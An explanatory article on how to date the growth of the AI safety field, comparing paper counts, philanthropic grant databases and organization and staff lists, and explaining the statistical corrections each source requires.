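# Measuring when AI safety grew: data series, response lags and event-study designs

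## What it means to say that AI safety grew

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the early 2000s only a handful of people did this work full time, some of them at a small American nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2025 more than a thousand people did. In between, the field gained company teams, university centers, government institutes and a regular place at the main AI conferences.

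People disagree about when the field grew fastest and why, though few doubt that it grew. Explaining the growth requires dating it first, because a gift made in 2022 cannot explain growth that had happened by 2021. The dates depend on how the person counting defines AI safety.

### The narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, AI safety covers risks from advanced AI, such as systems that pursue unintended goals, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. The broad sense also includes robustness (whether a system still works on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), fairness, explainability and similar topics.

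In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the narrow view the Catastrophic Conception and defend a broad one, the Safety Conception, under which a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that many researchers would accept the broad view if asked, yet often speak and act as if the narrow one were right. They care about the boundary because it affects who works with whom and which experts governments listen to. Measuring growth doesn't require settling which view is right, but it does require using one definition throughout.

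Counting papers requires more detailed rules. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, deliberately defines AI safety broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job under real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias and explainability but ordinarily excludes research agendas and much work on public policy. A broad count can therefore miss papers that a narrow one would include. On a strict reading, ETO's definition might even exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's early technical agenda. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a much narrower definition. It counts only papers on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and puts fairness and the reliability of ordinary models in other classes.

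ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, while Silva found 2,182 papers for 2020 to 2025. Much of that gap arises because ETO searched scholarly articles in general, if they had English titles and abstracts, while Silva searched ten conferences. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) offers a closer comparison with Silva. It used keywords to count safety papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and its scope included hate speech, misinformation and factual errors. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of all papers, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Silva's narrow count, from a largely overlapping set of conferences, was 160 papers (1.5%) in 2023 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

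The choice of count also changes when safety appears to have grown. On the broad count, safety already made up 9% of AI research in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect on published papers, and its share then rose by about a third. On the narrow count, safety was marginal until 2023 and jumped to 580 papers (4.0%) in 2024. An analyst using the narrow series will look for a cause shortly before 2024, while one using the broad series also has to explain the earlier growth. Some of the difference may come from method, because Chalkidis and Søgaard matched keywords and Silva had a language model read titles and abstracts.

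Even a fixed definition can distort when AI safety appears to have grown. Silva classifies adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) as safety in large language models but as reliability in narrow vision models. A research group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore enter the series only in 2025, though its work had hardly changed. However, adversarial robustness and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) make up about a quarter of Silva's safety papers, too few to produce the rise from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

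If the meaning of "AI safety" widens, a series that counts whoever uses the label will rise even if nobody does any additional work. Such a rise is a measurement break, because what the series counts has changed and the field may not have grown. Semafor reported in 2024 that the term had recently widened from existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) to matters such as bias, and that some people in the field objected. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) similarly describes a field that began with alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and later took in technical governance and system safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found research on a wide range of risks across the whole life of an AI system.

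### Who does the work

Philanthropic funders paid for much of the early work. The largest, Open Philanthropy, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a data series of its grants has to combine records under both names. The money goes largely to nonprofits, such as MIRI and the evaluation group METR, and to university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fund their own safety teams. Governments became involved later, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023. Both institutes have since changed their names.

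Many recruits come from training programs such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Much of the discussion happens on two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, often before anything appears in a journal or at a conference. No single data series covers all of this activity, because funders leave records of grants, nonprofits leave founding dates and staff lists, university groups leave papers, and forums leave dated posts.

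### Ideas, money and capability progress

One explanation of the growth is that arguments about the danger of advanced AI persuaded people. If so, books and forum debates should come first, then recruits, then grants and papers. Another is that large gifts created jobs, in which case grants should rise first, then organizations and staff, then papers. A third is that progress in AI capabilities gave people a reason to worry. In that case, striking model releases should come first, followed by rising interest in many places at once, including among people neither the forums nor the funders had reached.

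Accounts of the field's history give some support to each of these explanations. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose worries *Concrete Problems* then turned into a technical program. Critics point to funding. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, claimed that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). *Studying People to Study AI* ties the field's formal beginnings in the mid-2010s to the adoption of AI systems in practice, which fits the capability explanation better.

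Dates can help to choose between these accounts only if each is tied to a date, which is hard to do for the ideas explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The field stayed tiny for the next half century, so the idea alone cannot have been enough to make it grow. Someone defending the ideas explanation has to point to something later and more specific, such as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, or to the spread of the idea among people who could act on it.

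The events also happened close together. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists a widely noticed article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, in April 2014, and the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in May. By 2015, AI experts had published an open letter and Elon Musk had donated $10 million to the institute. A series with one figure per year can barely separate the warnings from the money. The warnings may also have prompted the donation, which then paid the researchers. In that case, the useful question is which of these steps had been missing before.

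### Stocks, flows and rates of growth

A stock is the amount that exists at a date, such as the number of people a field employs. A flow is the amount added in a period, such as the grants funders make or the papers published in a year. Next year's staff equals this year's staff plus the people who join, minus the people who leave, so hiring can fall by half while the staff keeps growing, as long as more people join than leave. A slowdown shows up in hiring first, and someone who looks only at total staff may date it too late or miss it.

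Take a field that grows from 400 to 1,100 people in three years, which are the full-time equivalents that McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated for 2022 and 2025. The absolute growth is 700 people and the percentage growth is 175%. Dividing 175% by three gives 58% a year, which is too high, because each year's growth builds on the year before. The right annual rate comes from the number that turns 400 into 1,100 when one multiplies by it three times:

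(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) = 2.75^(1/3) ≈ 1.40

So the field grows about 40% a year. At that rate, its doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln 1.40, or about two years.

| Year | People | Added during the year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | – | – |
| 1 | 560 | 160 | 40% |
| 2 | 785 | 225 | 40% |
| 3 | 1,100 | 315 | 40% |

The number of people added almost doubles between the first year and the third, even though the growth rate stays constant. On an ordinary chart the curve gets steeper, which can make it look as if some event launched the field. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 400 to 800 is as tall as the step from 800 to 1,600. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, and a bend means that the rate changed.

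The two middle rows were calculated rather than observed. A field that grew from 400 to 420, then 450, then 1,100 would have the same average growth rate but a very different history. Two estimates three years apart are enough to calculate that rate, but finding when the growth happened requires data from the years in between.

Percentage growth also looks larger when the starting number is small. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, the yearly output of AI safety articles grew 1,481% for those with Indian authors and 66% for those with American authors. Yet over the whole period there were 11,829 articles with American authors and 2,327 with Indian authors. Similarly, in the early years of a field, an organization of two people that adds four more grows by 200%.

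### Count and share

AI research as a whole also more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Some conferences grew even faster. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that ICLR, a leading conference, accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025. The count of safety papers can therefore rise every year while their share, which is that count divided by the number of all AI papers, stays the same.

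The growth of a count is the growth of the share multiplied by the growth of the total. In Silva's data, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025. The ten conferences together became 2.9 times as large, and safety's share became about 13 times as large, so most of the rise was a shift toward safety. In Chalkidis and Søgaard's broad count, most of the rise came from the growth of the conferences, since the number of papers more than tripled from 2022 to 2025 while the share rose only from 9% to 12%. ETO found that safety research grew 312% from 2018 to 2023, slightly more than quadrupling, but still made up only about 2% of AI research.

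A careful analyst reports both the count and the share. The count measures how much work goes into a problem. The share is better for testing whether researchers turned toward safety in particular, but it can understate the effect of capability progress as a possible cause of growth. If better models drew many people into AI research and some of them went into safety, dividing by the total removes part of that effect.

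### What would have happened otherwise

To say that an event caused growth is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the event. No data series records the latter, called the counterfactual, because the event did take place.

Suppose that in the example above a donor made a very large gift at the start of the third year, when the field had 785 people, and that a year later it had 1,100. If the field would have grown 40% anyway, as in the two years before, the gift added nobody. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 20%, the field would have reached only 942 people, and the gift added 158. The recorded numbers are the same in both cases. The first answer assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, but a field may well be running short of money or recruits just when a donor steps in. Analysts cannot directly check an assumption about how the field would have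 grown without the gift, but they can make it more or less believable, for instance by looking at a similar field that received no gift.

The order of the work matters. The analyst first chooses a definition, since that decides what belongs in the data, and then collects several series and corrects them for gaps and changes in the counting rules. The next step is to account for lags, the delays between a cause and its appearance in a series. A paper from 2024 may result from a decision made in 2022. The analyst then tests for structural breaks, which are dates when the level or growth rate of a series changes by more than its earlier pattern can explain. The last step is to study causes. Finding no break does not rule out that an event had an effect, because the event may have kept the field growing when it would otherwise have stalled.

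## Dating growth in funding from grant databases

The claim that money drove the growth of AI safety requires evidence that the money came first. Several large funders publish lists of their grants, which can be added up by year to see when the total rose. But the funders date their grants differently, they give money to each other, and one large grant can make up much of a year's total. Without corrections, a yearly series can put a surge in the wrong year or show one that never happened.

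### What each funder records

The database that Open Philanthropy built lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The date is a month, such as April 2023 for a $6.9 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, and is best read as the month of the award. The entry appears later, typically within a few months, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Totals for the latest months therefore look too low, and an analyst should leave those months out or count them again half a year later. Some grants never appear. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the funder withholds some to protect recipients' safety or privacy, and others because publicity could help political opponents. The missing grants are thus more likely to concern policy than technical research.

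The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its list gives each grant's round, donor, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose. Grants are dated only by the name of the round, such as "SFF-2021-H1" for the first half of 2021. SFF ran half-yearly rounds in 2020 and 2021 but a single main round in 2025, so its list can't support a monthly or quarterly series.

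The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, often to individuals. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *EA Funds has a public grants database* says that each entry lists the fund, a project summary, the recipient and the payout amount, and that new entries will appear soon after each payment. These records come closest to showing when money changed hands. By mid-2026, however, the LTFF had not published a payout report for a long time, so a recent year with no entries may only mean that nobody has posted the grants.

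The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Its website and grant database went offline, but archived copies still list its awards, such as $5 million to the nonprofit Ought for a research tool. But some recipients may never have received the money or may have had to return it. Anyone building a series should save a dated copy of every database, because a funder can close or edit its records.

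None of these lists gives the date when the funder decided to make the grant, which an analyst would most want when asking what prompted it. Combining the lists also introduces errors. *EA Grants Database*, a site launched in 2026, uses a script to merge several funders' records. Early users noticed that its smallest grants looked like parsing errors and that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages did. Its creator fixed both problems, but data downloaded a week earlier would have shown a false, sudden collapse in funding.

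### From a list of grants to a yearly series

The first step is to decide which grants were for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's focus areas help only partly. It filed $2.6 million for computing resources at Berkeley under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but put a $200,000 AI safety conference under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which also covers other dangers. Selecting only the AI category will miss much of the spending on training and events. Until mid-2025 the funder also wrote a short summary of most grants, but it has since stopped, so recent grants are harder to classify.

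SFF usually lists a grant's purpose only as "general support", so an analyst has to look up each recipient. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) did this for all 89 organizations in that year's round. Of the $34.2 million total, $28.2 million went to organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI, or $30.6 million if those that did some AI work are included, so the choice of definition doesn't matter much. But many earlier recipients had recently moved into AI, and the analysis considered only their work in the last two years. Applying the same labels to a grant from 2020 would date the shift toward AI too early.

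The next correction removes transfers between funders. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, and the LTFF spent about $4.3 million on AI safety that year. Adding the two gives about $7.4 million, but only about $4.3 million reached people doing the work. The analyst has to consistently count money either when the original donor gives it or when the last funder pays it out. The choice can change the year in which money is counted, since a donation in December may fund grants the following spring. Tallinn's gifts need the same treatment because he gave the LTFF about $2.1 million through SFF in 2021.

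A published total can also overlap with another program's list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced $21.3 million for the second half of 2023, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose largest donor was also Tallinn. Adding Lightspeed's own list to SFF's total would count the $9.6 million twice.

Multi-year grants cause the largest distortions. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million to cover five years. The funder's database puts the whole sum in 2021, while an even spread gives $2.2 million a year. Suppose that all other grants stayed at $20 million every year:

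| Year | Total with the grant booked in 2021 | Total with the grant spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 2021 | $31.0 million | $22.2 million |
| 2022 | $20.0 million | $22.2 million |
| 2023 | $20.0 million | $22.2 million |
| 2024 | $20.0 million | $22.2 million |
| 2025 | $20.0 million | $22.2 million |
| 2026 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |

Booking the grant in one year makes funding jump 55% and then fall 35%, which could be mistaken for donors losing interest. Spreading it over several years raises funding by 11% until the money runs out. The booked series is better for studying what made a donor give, because the decision came in or before 2021, while the spread series is better for studying how much work the money paid for. However, many entries don't list a grant's length, so the analyst has to guess how long to spread it, and the first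 years of the spread series come out too low unless they include earlier grants that were still running.

The analyst then separates recommended or approved grants from money actually paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million in recommended funding, of which recipients had received $6.2 million when the announcement came out. A further $9.7 million depended on recipients raising matching money from other donors, and most of the rest was still to be paid. This problem is serious for the Future Fund, because its donor went bankrupt within a year, but small for Coefficient Giving, which reports that over 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved eventually received funding.

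The last step is to convert each grant to 2024 dollars by multiplying it by the 2024 price index and dividing by the index for the year of the grant. American consumer prices rose about 16% from 2021 to 2024, so the $11 million grant was worth nearly $13 million in 2024 dollars. This adjustment matters little in a field whose funding grew many times over. Rising costs within the field may matter more, because when money goes into higher pay, funding grows faster than the number of people it supports. Coefficient Giving says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it encourages recipients to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent.

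### McAleese's series for 2014 to 2024

Stephen McAleese, who also made the staff estimates for 2022 and 2025 quoted earlier, built the most useful public series of this kind. He used the narrow definition of AI safety, took grants from the databases of the four funders above and added some large individual gifts. To avoid double counting, he removed Open Philanthropy's donations to the LTFF. He counted Future Fund grants only up to the start of August 2022, because the bankruptcy meant recipients might have to return later ones. That left about $32 million in Future Fund grants, which he thought could still be too high.

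A reader who checked McAleese's calculations in 2023 quoted the yearly amounts in his spreadsheet. They rise, but very unevenly:

| Year | Amount in the spreadsheet | Smoothed amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0 | $0 |
| 2015 | $1.2 million | $0.5 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $2.9 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $19.0 million |
| 2018 | $4.3 million | $13.1 million |
| 2019 | $63.8 million | $33.4 million |
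| 2020 | $19.6 million | $27.9 million |
| 2021 | $90.8 million | $53.0 million |
| 2022 | $118.7 million | $79.3 million |

The amounts for 2017 to 2022 add up to $340 million. That is close to the $336 million McAleese gives for Open Philanthropy alone, so the total probably leaves out most other funders.

In these figures, funding fell 90% in 2018 and then grew fifteenfold in 2019, though the field itself had no such swings. McAleese attributes them to Open Philanthropy's large multi-year grants, and the grant sizes support this explanation. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was $257,000 but its mean was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants dominate its totals. SFF's grants were more even, with a median of $100,000 and a mean of $274,000. The LTFF's median was only $25,000. Counting grants as well as dollars is a simple check, because one large award adds only one to the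 count.

McAleese used an exponential moving average to smooth the swings. The last column of the table applies the weight he settled on after the reader's correction:

smoothed amount = 0.4 × this year's amount + 0.6 × last year's smoothed amount

The smoothed series shows the upward trend more clearly but makes dating harder. If funding doubled overnight and stayed there, the smoothed series would show only 40% of the rise in the first year, 64% by the second and 78% by the third, so a sudden change would look gradual. An analyst dating a change should therefore use the unsmoothed figures, preferably with the multi-year grants spread out.

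By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, SFF gave $30 million and then $13.2 million, and the LTFF gave $4.3 million and then $4 million. Together, these three main funders gave about $80 million in 2023 and $81 million in 2024. Silva's narrow count of safety papers more than tripled over the same period. The extra papers could have come from earlier grants, but not from a surge in these funders' recorded giving in 2024.

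Adding government money, company grant programs and smaller donors brought McAleese's total for 2024 to $111.2 million. This includes $10 million from a two-year, $20 million National Science Foundation (NSF) program. Some of this may be counted twice, because Open Philanthropy had contributed $5 million to the program.

### The gift that McAleese's chart leaves out

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. McAleese's chart includes other cryptocurrency gifts, such as $15 million to MIRI, but omits this one. Adding it to the $90.8 million in the table would make 2021 funding more than eight times as high, so 2021 would look like the year AI safety became well funded. Funding in 2022 would then show a fall of 84% instead of a rise of 31%.

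McAleese had good reason to leave out the $665 million gift. The institute did not spend most of the money in 2021, and the gift's size depended on cryptocurrency prices, which have nothing to do with AI. But leaving it out entirely understates funding, because the institute began to spend from a much larger reserve.

Spending from the gift is hard to estimate. One reader assumed that the institute could turn the cryptocurrency into $300 million and spend it over ten years, or $30 million a year. McAleese later estimated about $5 million for 2024, based on the grant programs the institute had announced for that year. Using the reader's figure would raise his 2024 total to $136 million, and spreading the full $665 million over ten years would raise it to $173 million. Some of the institute's giving also enters the series through SFF, since the institute funded at least $1.5 million of the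 grants in SFF's second round of 2023.

The most defensible approach is to record the gift in 2021 as an addition to the field's reserves (a stock) and count only the institute's grants and other spending in the yearly flow.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

Philanthropic funding grew much faster after 2024. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

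Coefficient's figure for 2024 is more than two and a half times the $63.6 million that McAleese counted from the public database. Part of the gap arises because Coefficient includes fieldbuilding, which is often listed under another heading in the database. McAleese also counted in January 2025, before Coefficient had published all its grants from late 2024, and some grants never become public. Because the gap is so large, his flat total for 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence that funding stood still.

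The apparent growth from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on which figures one compares. The first row below comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| What the figures cover | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety only, funder's own totals | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, funder's own totals | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |
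| Public database, two separate counts | $63.6 million | about $400 million | 6.3 times |

The last row exaggerates the growth. The 2025 count included two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general, while McAleese's 2024 count was narrower and probably incomplete. Joining the two creates a measurement break at the point where an analyst would look for a real change in funding.

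Multi-year grants matter more at this scale because new commitments can far exceed annual funding. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Together these are $138 million in new commitments but only about $58 million of funding a year. Work funded by Coefficient's $1 billion in AI grants will therefore continue well beyond 2026. The difference between commitments and payments may also explain why Coefficient's published totals seem inconsistent. The Next Web (2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes, about half of it to global health charities. The remainder is too small to cover over $1 billion in AI grants and the more than $150 million already given to biosecurity, unless some of the figures count commitments and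 others payments, or they date from different months.

Other funders grew too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025 and about $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, expected to raise its giving from about $30 million to as much as $100 million. SFF's main round came to $63.6 million across all causes, up from $34.3 million, but Dustin Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a donor. Moskovitz is also Coefficient's main backer, so adding the two funders' totals could count his SFF grants twice.

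The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but that includes medical research and other causes. A rough guess is that $250 million of it would go to AI safety. The main funders' public figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money more than once.

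Expected funding totals are poor data. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by the autumn that giving was on track to nearly triple. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff also expected to direct money from dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which may report the same money themselves.

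Coefficient's account of its own history only partly supports the view that money came first. It began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, but its chief executive recalls that a lack of talented people and clear strategy held back its early grants, so money alone was not enough. The recent surge in funding came partly in response to AI progress. Coefficient's technical team expanded its giving in 2025 after concluding that more capable models had made experimental safety research easier, and its head of AI grantmaking cites rapid progress as a reason for giving more in 2026. In these years, funding may therefore have passed on the effect of AI progress rather than being a separate cause. Most of the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had already supported the field for years, so AI progress had so far led existing donors to give more without bringing in many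 new ones.

### Government money

Governments announce funding in large sums that often cover several years and purposes. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, well over twice what McAleese recorded for Open Philanthropy in the whole year. The government did not specify at the time how many years the money would cover, and one estimate for 2024 was based on an assumed $20 million a year. Counting the full amount in 2023 would make Britain the largest funder of AI safety that year, but spreading it over five years would put it behind both Open Philanthropy and SFF.

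The definition of AI safety matters even more for public grants than for private ones. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, with trustworthy AI as one of several priorities. In 2023 it gave £31 million to a group of universities working on responsible AI. A broad series would include the second grant and some of the first, while a narrow one might include neither. McAleese's estimates of funding for academic work that the main philanthropic funders did not pay for ran from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on what counted as AI safety. His best guess was $1 million a year, or $11 million in 2023 with the NSF program included.

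### Why company spending is a guess

AI companies may spend more on safety than all grantmakers combined, but they don't publish comparable safety budgets. It is also hard to decide what such a budget should include. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, and the same engineers and computers may serve both purposes.

McAleese estimated what the safety teams of four companies would cost if they were nonprofits. He guessed the size of each team and the typical salary, then roughly doubled the salary to allow for benefits, offices, computing and other costs. He based this multiplier on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total spending was 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's was 3.3 times.

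| Company | Safety staff | Cost per person | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

McAleese's estimate for the four companies was $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). He considered it conservative, since a company like OpenAI probably spends far more on computing than a nonprofit does. It is also badly out of date, because he assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees. By early 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, safety staff at the largest companies could earn millions of dollars a year. By his method, a team of 100 people earning $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, more than six times his estimate for all four companies.

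For dating growth, the lack of yearly figures for company spending is a bigger problem than uncertainty about its level. The reader who projected the total for 2024 put company spending at $30 million, almost the same as McAleese's earlier guess. If an analyst carries one guess forward, company spending looks constant and the estimated total grows too slowly, even while the teams are expanding. Analysts can date staff lists and job histories by year, so these give a better idea of when the teams expanded.

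## Dating growth in organizations and staff from founding and closure dates

A second way to date the growth of AI safety is to use a list of organizations, which can include company teams whose budgets are secret. Because nobody has kept a complete list since the field began, analysts collect the organizations they can find today and use their founding and closure dates to reconstruct the list for earlier years.

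A count of organizations needs only those dates. A group that opened in 2016 and closed in 2024 adds one to every year from 2016 to 2024. A staff series needs more:

staff in year t = the sum of each organization's staff in year t, over all organizations open that year

Most lists give only current staff, so the analyst has to assume each organization's past size. That assumption can shift the estimated dates of much of the growth by several years.

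### McAleese's lists of organizations

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has the fullest public lists of AI safety organizations and their staff. He found organizations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web, and visited their websites. He estimated staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and called the final figure for each organization an intuitive guess. His technical list had 70 organizations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organizations still active in 2025. After a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people and with 40, he merged the entries and corrected the total to 629 FTEs, with 604 at active organizations. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, had 45 organizations with 489 FTEs.

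He fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. For technical work, an exponential curve fitted best, with organizations growing 24% a year and staff 21%. For non-technical work, a straight line fitted well, although growth sped up around 2023. He also gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical work, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth rate isn't constant. The 30% matches the average annual growth in his table's total, from 10 people in 2010 to 489 in 2025. All 10 are DeepMind's present policy staff, whom he counts from the year the company opened. If the true number in 2010 was one, the average rate would be 51%.

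The founding years alone contain useful evidence, since they don't depend on any guess about staff. Sorting McAleese's entries by founding year gives:

| Year | New technical organizations | New non-technical organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 | 5 | 2 |

Technical organizations began to multiply in 2021, well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Non-technical ones did not until 2023, when governments and the public were paying more attention to AI. A single event is therefore unlikely to explain both increases. The technical increase also looks too large to be explained by gaps in McAleese's list. Only 3 of the technical organizations he lists opened in 2019 and 2020, compared with 23 in the next two years, so he would have to have missed about 20 from the earlier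 period for the two periods to be equal.

### Present staff carried back to the founding year

The staff series is much less reliable. One reader who had been around the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worked on existential risk from AI then, while McAleese's chart showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, explaining that his model gives each organization its present number of staff for every year since it opened. For example, the table lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which opened in 2010, so the series includes all 30 in every year from 2010 on.

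When an existing organization expands its safety work, the 2025 series therefore records the growth in the wrong year. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, shows the size of the error because it contains staff estimates from 2022. It lists 15 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 series has 40 from 2021. For the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Britain, it lists 10 people, while the 2025 series has 40 from 2018 on, so about 30 hires that probably happened after 2022 appear at least four years too early.

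Hiring of this kind was common. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarized more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, and reported a big increase in the number of people working on AI safety, driven partly by newcomers and partly by organizations moving existing effort into it. Founding dates don't show such moves, including one of his examples, in which the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities started an AI policy think tank.

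In 2022, McAleese used a different assumption, that each organization grows steadily from zero to its present size. Applying it to the corrected 2025 list shows how much the staff estimates depend on the growth assumption. An organization that opened in 2021 and has 40 people in 2025 is counted as having 8 people in 2021, 16 in 2022, and so on. Closed groups reach their listed size in the year they close and are then dropped from the count.

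| Year | Technical staff, present size from the start | Technical staff, steady growth | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 24 | at most 30 |
| 2017 | 110 | 41 | about 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | about 50 |
| 2022 | 386 | 185 | 100 to 277 |
| 2024 | 605 | 453 | – |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | – |

The other estimates are rough. They come from the reader's memory of 2015 and, for later years, from figures that McAleese collected or estimated in 2022. The figure of 277 also includes 80 people outside the listed organizations. Even so, the figures that assume steady growth are closer to these estimates in every year.

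The two versions also differ on when the field grew. With present staff carried back, 52% of the growth between 2020 and 2025 had happened by 2022, compared with only 20% with steady growth. An analyst with the same list of organizations would therefore conclude that most of the expansion came either before or after ChatGPT, depending on the version used.

Steady growth is still an assumption. As McAleese pointed out, it fails for organizations that hire quickly and then level off, as a government institute with a large starting budget might. Some groups also shrink, as OpenAI's technical safety staff did in his estimates, from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025. Even the higher version can therefore be too low for a particular organization and year.

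### Why the growth rates disagree

McAleese's fitted growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff conflicts with his separate totals. He estimated about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, a doubling in three years, which implies growth of 26% a year, or 30% using the unrounded figures of 277 and 604. The rates differ partly because the 21% covers the whole period since 2010 and the 26% only the last three years. But the reconstructed series grows just 16% a year over those three years, because it starts from 386 people in 2022 instead of 277.

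The difference is larger for the whole field, which includes non-technical organizations. The reconstructed total for 2022 is 680 people, which implies growth of 17% a year to 2025, compared with 40% a year from McAleese's separate totals.

Comparing estimates made at two different dates avoids applying recent staff numbers to earlier years, but the two lists cover different groups. The 2022 count of 277 included 80 "other" people, such as independent researchers, students and participants in training programs, whom McAleese found by going through the authors on the AI Alignment Forum. The 2025 list has no such entry. Excluding these people, the total grew from 197 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or 45% a year.

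That is too fast, because the later list also contains older organizations that the earlier one had missed. The 604 people in 2025 divide as follows:

| Where they work | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Organizations on the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Organizations dated 2022 or earlier but absent from that list | 143 |
| Organizations that opened later | 238 |

Without the 143 people in the middle row, the total grows from 197 to 461, or 33% a year. This is the fairest comparison the two lists allow, but the rate may still be somewhat high because McAleese searched more thoroughly in 2025 and may have found new groups that his earlier methods would have missed.

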